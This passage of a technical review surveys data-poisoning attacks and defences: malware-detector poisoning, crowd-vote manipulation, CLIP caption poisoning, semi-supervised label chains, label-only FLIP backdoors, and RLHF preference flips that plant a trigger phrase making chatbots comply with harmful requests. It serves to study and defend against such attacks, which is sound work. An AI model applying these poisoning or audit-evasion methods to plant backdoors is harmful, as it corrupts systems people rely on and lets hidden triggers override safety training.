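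For Android malware, the labeller is a set of antivirus programs, so Suciu and colleagues could test it directly. They attacked Drebin, a malware detector. Ten antivirus engines on VirusTotal label its training apps, and an app counts as malicious if at least two of them flag it. The attacker wants Drebin to pass a malicious app that it would otherwise catch, so the poison has to be labelled benign. To make the poison, the attacker takes benign apps and adds some of the malicious app's features, such as permission to read the user's contacts. The attacker can leave out the features most likely to make the antivirus engines flag an app.

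Suciu and colleagues built over 19,000 of these apps, changing only what each app declares in its manifest file, and submitted them to VirusTotal. Of these, 89% passed as benign. The other 11% would have entered the training set as malware and worked against the attacker, who in this scenario releases every app without checking its label first. An attacker who did check could drop them. The 89% is the share of apps that got the desired label, not the share of attacks that succeeded, which was much lower when the attacker knew little about the detector.

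In the other two test cases, the labeller hardly constrains the attacker because, as in the spam attack, the labels and the model's features come from different evidence. One system uses Twitter posts and public databases to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. Its labels depend on whether a working exploit exists, so an attacker can change the features by posting tweets about a vulnerability without changing its label. The other system predicts data breaches from signs of poor security, including blacklists of suspicious internet addresses, and takes its labels from published reports of breaches. An attacker who corrupts a blacklist changes an organisation's features, but the organisation still has no reported breach.

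### What inspectors catch

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested how well people spot poison when they are looking for it. They made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each and poisoned 10% of the images in each dataset, using a different published attack for each. They recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and assigned three experts to each dataset, so nobody saw more than one. The experts saw each image with its label and judged whether the image was clean and consistent with the label.

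| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Poisoned images the experts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.33% |
| Label and image | 10 | 10.8% on average |
| Image only | 5 | over 86% on average |

The experts removed 91.67% of the label-flipped images but also wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean ones. On image-only attacks, they did little better than random flagging, which would miss 90% of the poisoned images if it flagged a tenth of all images.

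Each dataset started with 900 clean images and 100 poisoned ones. At the average false-alarm rate, inspection leaves about 818 of the clean images. In the label-flip case, it also leaves about 8 poisoned images, so the poisoned share falls from 10% to about 1%. In the image-only case, it leaves at least 86 poisoned images, and the share falls only to about 9.5%.

The image-only result came from clean-label attacks, so there were no false labels to find. People can see and remove most false labels, but they have no comparable way to see that a correctly labelled image will mislead a neural network.

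The label-flip figure comes from only one attack and three inspectors, and works out at 275 correct judgements out of 300. CIFAR-10 images are also tiny, and Zeng and colleagues say that the effect of image resolution still needs study. The experts had an advantage over ordinary labellers because they knew that some images might be poisoned and were asked to find them.

Whether a 90% success rate is good enough depends on the attack. An attacker who flips labels to lower a model's overall accuracy wastes most of the effort. But about 1.3% of the images left after inspection would still be poisoned, and Zeng and colleagues point out that published backdoor attacks, which change both label and image, have succeeded with as little as 0.01%. They also considered a more demanding use of human checking, producing a small clean set that automatic defences can use as a reference. One such defence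 found 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 of its reference images were clean, but 3.11% when one was poisoned.

### Outvoting a malicious worker

A malicious worker can give an ordinary image a false label, and false labels alone are enough to plant some backdoors. The usual protection is to give each item to several workers and take the majority answer. Raff and colleagues note that this makes the attack harder, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

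Suppose a share m of the workers is malicious, and each item goes to an odd number k of workers, drawn independently. Honest workers are always right, and malicious workers all give the same wrong label. The majority is wrong exactly when more than half of the k workers are malicious. With three workers, this happens if two or three are malicious, which has probability 3m²(1 − m) + m³. In general, the probability is the sum of C(k, j) m^j (1 − m)^(k − j) over every j greater than k/2, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j workers out of k.

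| Votes per item | 10% of workers malicious | 30% of workers malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 9.9% |

Voting works very well when few workers are malicious. Five votes per label cost five times as much as one and reduce corruption by more than 90%. When 30% of workers are malicious, five votes reduce it by less than half, and at 50%, extra votes have no effect.

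The protection is stronger than the table suggests against an attacker who needs particular labels. In the example of the classifier on a line, the attacker needed 26 false labels to get the input at 4 classified as B. An attacker who controlled a tenth of the workers could expect to corrupt that many among 260 suitable items if each item got one vote, but would need about 3,000 suitable items if each got five. Gupta and colleagues' attack on a handwritten 0 required changing only two labels, but they had to be specific ones. Someone who controlled a tenth of the workers would have a 1% chance of corrupting both with one vote per item, and about a 0.007% chance with five.

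All of this depends on the assumptions, and an attacker can work on several of them.

Malicious workers can collude on which wrong label to give and on which items to label. With two classes, they don't need to coordinate their labels, because there is only one wrong answer. With ten classes, workers who each picked a wrong answer at random would often split their votes, and an honest minority could win. The table assumes that they coordinate, as an error-specific attacker would want them to. Collusion on items is more damaging. If workers can choose their own tasks, three accomplices can all pick the same item and win a five-person vote every time, even in a workforce of a thousand. The calculation assumes that the platform assigns items at random and that each account belongs to a different person.

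Malicious workers can also give false answers only on the items they want to target. Employers often include test questions with known answers to catch careless or dishonest workers. Someone who lies about 20 images out of 5,000 will pass nearly all of these tests, because few if any of the 20 are likely to be test questions.

Honest mistakes help the attacker because they can supply some of the wrong votes needed for a majority. Suppose there are two classes, 10% of workers are malicious, and the rest make independent mistakes 10% of the time. Each vote is then wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the majority of five votes is wrong 5.1% of the time. Malicious workers or honest mistakes alone would each produce a wrong label 0.86% of the time, so together they cause about three times as many wrong labels as the sum of their separate effects. The effect is smaller with more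 classes, since honest mistakes are spread over several wrong answers. It is larger for ambiguous items that many people misread in the same way, and an attacker who can choose the items will look for those.

Real error rates can be far above 10%. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowd workers to judge what the word "they" referred to in English sentences. They had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost of 100 usable answers from $40.98 to $93.33. Among the remaining workers, self-described English-language experts were right 68.5% of the time. If five honest workers with that accuracy voted independently on a task with two possible answers, the majority would be wrong about 18% of the time. That is slightly worse than the result of five votes from a workforce in which 30% are malicious and the rest never make mistakes.

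### Weighting workers by reliability

If some workers are much better than others, it seems wasteful to count their votes equally. Truth-discovery methods estimate each worker's reliability from the answers themselves and give reliable workers more weight. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied two of them. The simpler one, called CRH, repeats two steps until the results settle:

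1. Estimate each item's value as the weighted average of the workers' answers.
2. Give each worker the weight log(D/d), where d is the total distance between that worker's answers and the current estimates, and D is the same total for all workers together.

The method reduces the influence of workers who often disagree with the consensus, whether they are careless or malicious. This improves protection against an attacker who always gives false answers. But the method treats agreement with other workers as evidence of honesty, so an attacker can gain trust by agreeing on items that don't matter to them.

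Weighting workers' votes can make the answers more accurate on average and still remove the guarantee that an honest majority wins. Suppose the workers' distances add up to 100. Two malicious workers have been careful and have a distance of 5 each, so each has a weight of log 20, or about 3.0. Three honest but less precise workers have a distance of 20 each, so each has a weight of log 5, or about 1.6. If these five vote on an item and the two malicious workers agree on a false label, that label wins by 6.0 to 4.8, though it would lose a plain majority vote.

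Fang and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this systematically when workers give numbers instead of choosing classes. They used temperature forecasts for American cities, a synthetic dataset with 500 workers, and a dataset called Emotion, in which 38 workers rated 700 texts for emotions such as surprise on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The attacker adds malicious workers and picks target items, 60 of them in Emotion. Like model poisoning, the attack is a two-level problem. The inner level is the aggregation method, and at the outer level the attacker adjusts the malicious answers to push the targets' final values as far as possible from where they were. Every malicious answer must stay within the range of the honest answers for that item, so that it doesn't stand out.

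When 10% of the workers were malicious, the mean squared error on the targets in Emotion reached 93.69, so the ratings moved by roughly 10 points on the 200-point scale. Under the experiment's rules, each targeted text had one malicious worker and ten honest ones. If all eleven had equal weight, the malicious worker's answer would have to be more than 100 points from the others' average to move the rating this far. The attack also did more damage than malicious workers who answered at random or always gave the highest honest value.

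Where a malicious worker has little chance of changing the result, the optimiser abandons the target and makes that worker answer like everyone else. This raises the worker's reliability weight, which gives their answers more influence on other items. In a test where 20% of the workers were malicious, the malicious workers ended up with higher reliability weights than the honest ones.

In these experiments, the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest answer. Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who could see only some of the honest answers on the targeted items. The attack did less damage as the attacker saw fewer answers, but in most cases it still did more than the two simpler attacks.

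They proposed two defences. One sorts the workers on each item by their answers, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of these averages, so a few extreme answers affect only the groups at the ends. The other removes the workers whose absence would change the results most. It did better, but it requires the defender to know that an attack is happening and how many workers are malicious. Both reduced the errors considerably, but with 30% malicious workers the median method still had a squared error of 14.57 on the temperature forecasts, equivalent to an error of nearly 4 degrees.

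These results don't carry over directly to class labels. One person can always shift an average slightly, but can't change a simple majority vote if the other ten people agree. The attacker also only wanted large errors, in any direction, so the attack is targeted but error-generic. Still, Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar weaknesses in truth discovery for categories, and the way malicious workers increase their weight doesn't depend on the answers being numbers.

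### When the workers ask a chatbot

Voting protects a label only if the voters decide independently. This has been harder to assume since chatbots became widely available.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowd workers to collect written answers, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. This probably understates the problem, since the most experienced researchers noticed it more often. The paper also cites an earlier estimate that 30–40% of workers use AI for text production, and another in which 34% of participants on the platform Prolific admitted using it for open-ended questions. Professional trainers of AI models do it too. Tech Times UK reported in *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (September 2026) that several contractors who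 helped train OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI tools.

The survey and both estimates concern free text, and workers who only click on a label may behave differently. Clicking takes so little effort that a chatbot may not save any time. But workers who do use one are harder to catch, because the researchers in the survey relied mostly on writing style, which clicks lack, and on unusually fast answers.

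Suppose each worker has a 34% chance of copying the same chatbot's answer, and everyone else is honest and always right. With five votes per item, the chatbot's answer will get at least three votes, and therefore decide the label, 22% of the time. An attacker who can make images that the chatbot misreads as the desired class would then get false labels on about one in five of them, without employing any malicious workers. If every worker used the chatbot, the attacker would succeed every time, however many votes were collected.

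Some employers have stopped using crowd workers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which 47% of the experienced researchers in the survey had used, once had more than 500,000 workers signed up. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) reports that Amazon decided to close it on 30 September 2026. A dataset owner who replaces five workers with one model can no longer decide labels by vote. Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of polling several of them.

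Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also judged. Kohli took the majority human answer as correct and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, the voters are equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, which is about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters of the same quality.

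More sophisticated ways of combining votes didn't help much. Dawid–Skene, a well-known method that estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of agreement, scored 70.7% on these items, while a simple majority scored 72.0%. Such methods discount voters who disagree with the others, so they treat shared errors as agreement.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the human votes were ten labels per item drawn at random from the same 100 answers that defined what was correct. Still, people seem to make more varied mistakes than the models.

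An error-specific attacker also needs to know whether models that err give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

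*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It compared AI and human annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when annotators agree perfectly. Taking a majority vote among the models raised their agreement with individual people by 0.07 on average, and taking a majority among the people raised it by 0.08. So some of the difference between models' labels is individual noise, which voting removes about as well as it does for people. But annotators can agree on a wrong label, and all these studies used ordinary material. An attacker who supplies the inputs can look for ones that several models get wrong in the same way.

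## Pipelines where the attacker influences the labels anyway

A labeller protects a training set by judging each example independently of the attacker. This is premise 2 of the argument that an attacker must control the labels, and many pipelines don't satisfy it. Some have no labeller, and in others the labeller is the model itself or a stranger whose opinion is hard to check.

### Captions from the web

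Labelling the photographs in ImageNet cost an estimated several million dollars. CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, avoids this expense by learning from pictures that already have captions on the web. It has two networks, f for images and g for text, which map their inputs to vectors in the same space. For each picture a with caption b, training increases the inner product of f(a) and g(b), which measures how well the two match, relative to the inner products of mismatched pairs. To classify a new picture, the user compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and takes the best match.

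The caption serves as the label, and whoever posts the picture writes it. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how an attacker could exploit this. Their attacker pairs one target photograph with several captions about the desired class, such as basketball. With three of these pairs in a training set of 3 million, the model put the photograph into the desired class, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. In a set of 15 million, 15 pairs worked 20% of the time. A backdoor needed more poisoned pairs, and 300 out of 3 million worked about half the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary pictures.

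A caption gives slightly weaker control than a label, because training can match a picture to its caption by moving either one's embedding, and only moving the picture's helps this attacker. Carlini and Terzis therefore paired the picture with varied captions, since moving one picture's embedding is easier than moving the embeddings of many different sentences.

They contrast their backdoor, which needed 0.01% of the data, with clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers, which needed about 1%. Much of this gap probably comes from label control. A photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball is mislabelled, and the face-recognition backdoor of Chen and colleagues, whose attacker also chose the labels, needed about 0.01% too. If so, web captions are dangerous mainly because they let anyone who can post a picture control its label. Collecting more data may not help much, since in smaller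 versions of the training set, 300 poisoned pairs worked about as well among 50,000 examples as among 3 million.

Restoring premise 2 would require an independent check of each image against its caption. Doing this by hand for millions of pairs would eliminate the savings that made web data attractive. Automatic cleaning already removes duplicates and obvious noise, but it isn't designed to withstand an attacker. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence based on how images and captions match. Any such defence needs a standard for what matches, and that standard is less trustworthy if it comes from a model trained on the same poisoned pairs.

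### Labels the model gives itself

In semi-supervised learning, the owner labels a few examples and adds a much larger set without labels. The model predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, then trains on those predictions as if they were correct. One method, UDA, uses a prediction once the model is 95% confident in it. The attacker controls some of the unlabelled inputs but cannot write any labels.

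The earlier classifier on a line shows why this can be enough. Suppose the owner has labelled the point at 0 as A and the point at 10 as B, and the true boundary is at 5. The learner repeatedly finds the unlabelled point closest to a labelled one and copies the label across. The attacker wants the input at 2 classified as B, so they add unlabelled points at each whole number from 2 to 9. The learner labels 9 as B because it is next to 10, then 8 because it is next to 9, and so on down to 2. An honest person would have labelled the points below 5 as A, which would have stopped the chain.

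*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) built such chains out of images. Each chain changes gradually from an image that the owner has correctly labelled with the desired class to the target image. During training, the desired label spread along the chain much as it does in the toy example. Averaged over three datasets and the three most accurate learning methods, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when poison made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data (about 50 images on CIFAR-10), and 91% at 0.5%.

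The argument for label control fails here even though Premise 3 holds. Premise 3 is that the labeller and the model judge likeness in the same way, which is true by definition here because they are the same model. The labels are still wrong because a model halfway through training judges likeness poorly.

More accurate learning methods were easier to attack. The three most accurate methods on CIFAR-10 gave the attacker's answer more than 80% of the time, while four older ones, which reached only about 60% accuracy, rarely did. When Carlini deliberately made the better methods less accurate, they became harder to poison too. He suspects that good methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the poison. More labelled data often made the attack less successful, but not always. Going from 40 labelled images to 4,000 cut the attack's success against one method from five attempts in eight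 to one in eight, but its success against another stayed at seven in eight.

The attacker in these experiments knew at least one of the owner's labelled examples and used it to start the chain. Carlini also tested an attacker who knew none. With 1% of the data poisoned, that attacker made the model misclassify the target in all 48 attempts, but got the desired class in only 24.

Having a person label the whole chain would stop the attack but defeat the purpose of using unlabelled data. Carlini instead watches how the model's predictions change during training. The prediction for a poisoned image depends mostly on its neighbours in the chain, while the prediction for a natural image depends on many other images. This difference separated all the poisoned images from the clean ones whenever the attack had worked. The owner then deletes the poisoned images and retrains, which doubles the training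 compute. The attacks in this test were not designed to evade the check, and Carlini expects later ones to get past it.

### Annotators who control only labels

A malicious crowd worker can choose only the labels, not the inputs. That is often enough to attack one ordinary input, because the training set already contains images similar to the target. Relabelling a few of them, as in Gupta and colleagues' attack on a handwritten 0, puts B-labelled examples where premise 1 requires them.

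A backdoor is harder. The attacker wants trucks with a trigger pattern to be classified as deer, but no training image contains the trigger, and a worker who only writes labels cannot add it. There is nothing in the right region to relabel. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, found a way round this with the method called FLIP. It looks for false labels on ordinary images that change the model's parameters in the same way as triggered images would have:

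1. The attacker trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned dataset, which includes trucks with the trigger labelled as deer, and saves the parameters θ_k as training proceeds.
2. From a saved θ_k, the attacker takes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's poisoned batch and leads to θ_(k+1). The other uses clean versions of the same images, with labels the attacker can adjust, and leads to φ_(k+1). The attacker adjusts the labels to reduce ‖θ_(k+1) − φ_(k+1)‖² / ‖θ_(k+1) − θ_k‖², the distance between the two results relative to the size of the expert's step.
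3. The adjusted labels are fractional, such as 60% truck and 40% deer. The attacker flips the labels of the images for which the optimiser most strongly prefers a wrong class, and leaves the rest alone.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The table gives the share of triggered trucks that the victim model classified as deer, for three triggers:

| Labels flipped | Faint wave over the whole image | Patches in the four corners | Three altered pixels |
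|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave trigger and 1,000 flipped labels, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. The choice of images mattered a great deal, since a simpler attack that relabelled the images most similar to the trigger needed roughly ten times as many flips. The three-pixel trigger may be so hard to implant because ordinary photographs contain little that affects a model in the same way.

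The labels also worked on models they were not designed for. Labels designed on a ResNet-32 network had a 98% success rate on the related ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips. The success rate was 40% in a more extreme mismatch, where the victim retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained model. Jha and colleagues found that the attack depended more on knowing the victim's training images than on knowing the model.

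They present crowdsourcing as a realistic setting and argue that colluding workers could go unnoticed among ordinary labeling errors. But they tested the attack by changing labels in a file, without workers or votes. The attacker in the main experiments saw every training image, trained 50 expert models and could relabel any image. Under the five-vote majority rule described earlier, someone who controlled a tenth of the workers could expect to corrupt the labels of about 9 of the 1,000 chosen images.

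That obstacle disappears when the labeller is another model. In knowledge distillation, the owner trains a new "student" model on the answers of an existing "teacher", which may come from a stranger. An ordinary backdoor doesn't pass from teacher to student. One teacher classified images with the trigger as the attacker intended more than 99% of the time, but its student did so only 0.2% of the time, because the student was trained only on clean images, which the teacher labels correctly. A teacher whose answers are designed by a variant of FLIP can pass on a backdoor. This variant is stronger than the original because the teacher can adjust the probability of every class.

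### Auditing labels with a model that never saw them

The false labels in a FLIP attack are plainly false, so an independent check should reveal them. But the usual defences train a model on the suspect labels themselves, then look for anomalies in its feature representations. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show that these representations are a bad place to look, because training has already moved the relabelled images towards their false classes.

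They flipped 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels with FLIP and gave each image a suspicion score, the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label. They then measured how often a flipped image scored higher than a clean one, where random guessing gives 0.5. For a dog-to-cat attack, the result was 0.546 with the poisoned model's own features and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without the dataset's labels. When they trained the original network on correct labels, its features gave 0.995. The network can therefore learn to tell the images apart when it isn't trained to fit the false labels.

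The more important test is whether deleting suspicious images and retraining removes the backdoor. The best audit for this compared each image's DINOv2 features with the average of each class. The earlier defence SPECTRE, which Jha and colleagues recommend, served as the comparison:

| Attack | No defence | SPECTRE (deletes 20% of images) | DINOv2 audit (deletes about 6%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 99.7% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
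| Dog to cat | 94.7% | 51.3% | 24.3% |

On trucks, the audit also raised ordinary accuracy from 89.5% to 92.2%, almost what clean labels would have given. On dogs and two other pairs of similar classes, about a quarter of the attack's effect remained. A model trained on clean labels already mistakes 6.1% of triggered dogs for cats, so that error rate could not realistically fall to zero. The pattern makes sense because no truck in the dataset could be labelled "deer" and still agree with most of its neighbours, while 265 dogs could be labelled "cat" and do so. But only one of the four pairs had no such images, so there is little evidence that the audit works completely in these cases.

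A good detection score could be misleading, because most of it reflects how a method ranks images that no sensible defender would delete. On the dog attack, an established method for finding label errors scored slightly better than the audit, 0.959 against 0.951. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the trigger still worked on the retrained model 67% of the time with the established method, compared with 26% with the audit.

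Dey and Islam also gave the attacker the audit's code. When the attacker used only flips chosen to evade the class-average audit, the audit found just 1.4% of them. The cruder neighbour check found 58.5% and left only 5 inconspicuous flips available, compared with 579 for the class-average audit. Restricting the choice of flips also weakened the attack. After the defender deleted 5% of the data, these attacks succeeded 14% to 24% of the time, but the deletions accounted for only 4 to 5 percentage points of the reduction.

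This check comes closest, of those covered here for label-only backdoors, to restoring premise 2 without paying people to relabel everything, and it adds only about 8% overhead to training. But it needs a second labeller whose training covers the subject. DINOv2 was trained on web images much like those in CIFAR-10, and Dey and Islam did not test it on medical scans or satellite photographs, where it may measure similarity poorly.

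### Ratings that train chatbots

Developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences. A rater picks the better of two answers to a prompt, and this choice is the label. An attacker flips a rating by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. The rater may be a paid worker, but one of the datasets in *Best-of-Venom* (2024) took its preferences from the up- and down-votes of an online community. The platform that collects the ratings can also be the attacker. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes one that reverses ratings on a chosen topic.

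There are two common ways to use the ratings. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the chatbot trains directly on the rated pairs. The older method first trains a reward model to predict the ratings. The chatbot then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the chatbot to score higher.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how many flipped ratings it takes to plant a backdoor that makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests. The trigger was a fixed phrase at the end of the prompt. Under DPO, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs made a small model comply with 92.8% of harmful requests that contained the phrase, and poisoning 2% made it comply with all of them. Under the reward-model method, poisoning even 5% had almost no effect.

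The attacks worked better when the attacker also poisoned an earlier stage, in which the chatbot learns to imitate example answers before it learns from preferences. The attacker replaced some of the refusals among these examples with harmful answers. Clean preference training suppressed this poison when it was the only attack. Combined with poisoned ratings, however, it made the reward-model attack work on all but the smallest model, and under DPO it cut the share of flipped ratings needed for complete success from 2% to 1%. A likely reason is that PPO can only reinforce answers that the chatbot writes, so a corrupted reward model can't reinforce harmful answers if the chatbot never writes any.

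These figures overstate what a dishonest worker who only rates answers could do, because Sanderson and colleagues' attacker also adds the phrase to the prompts. Someone who both writes prompts and rates answers could do this. The result may also depend on the kind of backdoor. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the trigger was AI as a topic, and the aim was to make the chatbot volunteer negative opinions about it. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, the models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of those pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts.

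*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses an attacker who can only flip existing ratings. It studies a simplified form of DPO in which the model scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. The attacker wants training to end at particular weights θ†. At θ†, the honest ratings still produce a gradient g† that would move the weights away, so the flips have to cancel it. Each flip contributes a fixed vector of length at most 2β, where β is a setting of DPO, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) flips. For example, if ‖g†‖ is 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips to hit the target exactly.

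This is only a minimum, because the vectors come from comparisons already in the dataset, and there may be no combination of them that points the right way. Yang and colleagues also give certificates that can show, for some datasets and targets, that no attack with a given number of flips will succeed. Real chatbots are much more complicated than this model, and the effect of a flip changes as they are trained. *SAFER* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which flipping 0.3% of preference labels was enough to manipulate a model.

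Preferences are harder to check than photograph labels because honest raters often disagree. Suppose they disagree on 25% of pairs and an attacker has flipped 2%. If the owner has 1,000 random pairs rated again, about 260 of the new ratings will differ from the old ones, compared with 250 if there had been no attack. Chance alone moves this number by about 14 in either direction, so the owner could not reliably tell whether there had been an attack. A backdoor with a fixed phrase is easier to find. If the owner has 20 flipped pairs that share the phrase rated again, about 15 of the new ratings will differ, compared with 5 if the pairs had not been flipped.

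Some training avoids the problem by replacing the rater with a rule, such as a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference labels for an outsider to corrupt. This approach is limited to tasks where a rule can identify a good answer.

### Signing labels

The signatures that Raff and colleagues propose would help against some of these attackers. If raters sign the prompt, both answers and their choice before sending them, a platform that later swaps the answers invalidates the signature, as does an intruder who runs FLIP on a stored dataset. The owner has to receive the raters' keys through a channel the platform doesn't control, or the platform could sign the altered ratings itself.

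A signature doesn't help if the label was false from the start, as with a misleading caption. In semi-supervised learning, the false labels can't be signed beforehand because they are created during training.

Raff and colleagues also advise owners to keep track of who labels their data and how. Signatures can help with this if each worker has a separate key. If the owner discovers that a worker is dishonest, perhaps because an audit keeps flagging their labels, the owner can find everything that worker signed, have others relabel it and retrain the model.

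## Clean-label attacks: correct labels, misleading features

Premise 3 of the argument for label control is that the labeller and the model measure similarity in the same way. This is often false for neural networks, and an attacker can exploit the difference without influencing the labels.

### What people and networks look at

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the difference to non-robust features, which are patterns in the data that predict the class very well but that people cannot make sense of and small changes can destroy. In one experiment, they altered pictures slightly until a model put them in a different class, then labelled them with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks full of mistakes, such as dogs labelled "cat". Yet networks trained only on such pictures did well on ordinary ones,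 as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts. The altered dogs must have shared something with real cats that a network could learn from and a person could not see. A clean-label attack does the reverse, using labels that look right to people but conflict with the features the model detects.

Removing the non-robust features made networks harder to fool but also less accurate, so owners have a reason to keep those features. People and networks also rely on different features when pictures are unaltered. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) compared how people and a network judged which objects are alike, and found that people relied mostly on what the objects are, while the network relied mostly on how they look.

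Human and machine perception partly overlap. For some kinds of altered image, people agree with the machine's label more often than chance would predict. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that other altered images exploit only a blind spot in one trained model, rather than any real feature of the data. Poison that relies on such a blind spot would probably be of little use against another model.

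### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this difference into an attack. The attacker picks a target t, say a photograph of a fish, and a base image b, an ordinary photograph from the class they want, say a dog. The poison is the image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the network's feature representation of x, taken just before the final classification. The first term is small when the features of x are close to those of the fish, so that the network hardly distinguishes the two. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog, so that a person sees a dog. The number β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The search alternates between moving the features of x closer to the fish's and moving its pixels back towards the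 dog's.

An honest labeller calls the resulting image a dog. In the model's feature space, the image lies on top of the fish but has the label "dog", just like a point that an attacker with label control would insert. Training moves the boundary to put this point on the dog side. The fish is not in the training set, so no label keeps it on the fish side, and it usually ends up on the dog side too.

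In the first test, the owner froze a large network already trained to classify photographs and trained only a new last layer to tell dogs from fish. (This is called transfer learning, which is unrelated to the transfer of poison between models.) The training set had 900 pictures of each class plus one poison. Shafahi and colleagues repeated the attack with 1,099 different targets, and it succeeded every time. The model was typically 99.6% confident in the wrong answer, while its overall accuracy fell by only about 0.2 points from 99.5%. A test with two classes is weak evidence about error-specific attacks, but when the researchers added cats as a third class, the attack produced the chosen wrong answer for all 100 targets.

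The attack's perfect score depends on the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit any labels, including the poison's. *SAGE* tested the same attack on a network with 512 features and CIFAR-10's ten classes, or about 5,000 weights for 50,000 images. Even with 500 poisons, the attack succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials.

Retraining the whole network makes the attack harder. Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poison against a small network in which every layer could change, and the decision boundary stayed where it was. Training on the correctly labelled poison instead changed the early layers, so that they no longer gave the poison and the target the similar features the attack relied on. The network came to represent the poison as an ordinary member of its labelled class, and the target stayed in its own class.

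They overcame this by using about 50 poisons, each made from a different base image, and blending a copy of the target into each one at 30% opacity. The poisons then shared some visual features with the target, so the network could not easily learn to separate all of them from it. With 50 poisons, the network classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were aeroplanes that the model already found hard to recognise, the attack made it classify 70% of them as frogs, compared with 53% for aeroplanes picked at random. The attack needed the optimisation, the blending and the variety of base images.

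People can notice such a blend. Shafahi and colleagues think an unsuspecting labeller would almost certainly label the 30% blends correctly, but they did not test this with labellers. They also concede that some of the aeroplane poisons do not look clean.

### The example on a line, with a hidden feature

The classifier on a line can show how a correct label comes to have the same effect as a false one. It puts the boundary midway between the average of 100 A examples at 0 and the average of 100 B examples at 10. If every label is correct, no number of poisoned examples could make it classify the input at 2 as B.

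Suppose each example has a second quantity, u, that people cannot see. People label the example by its position x, but the model classifies it by x − u. In ordinary data u = 0, so the model and the labeller give every example the same label, and no test on ordinary data would reveal that they use different quantities.

The attacker adds poisons with x = 10 and u = 10. The labeller sees an example at 10 and correctly labels it B. The model trains on a B at 0, where an attacker who could choose labels freely would have put one. The attack therefore requires the same 151 poisons.

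The number depends on how large a shift the attacker can hide. The best poison sits at x = 5, the lowest position that people still call B, and uses the largest u available:

| Largest hidden shift | Where the model sees the poison | Poisons needed to flip the input at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 4 | No number is enough |
| 2 | 3 | 601 |
| 3 | 2 | 301 |
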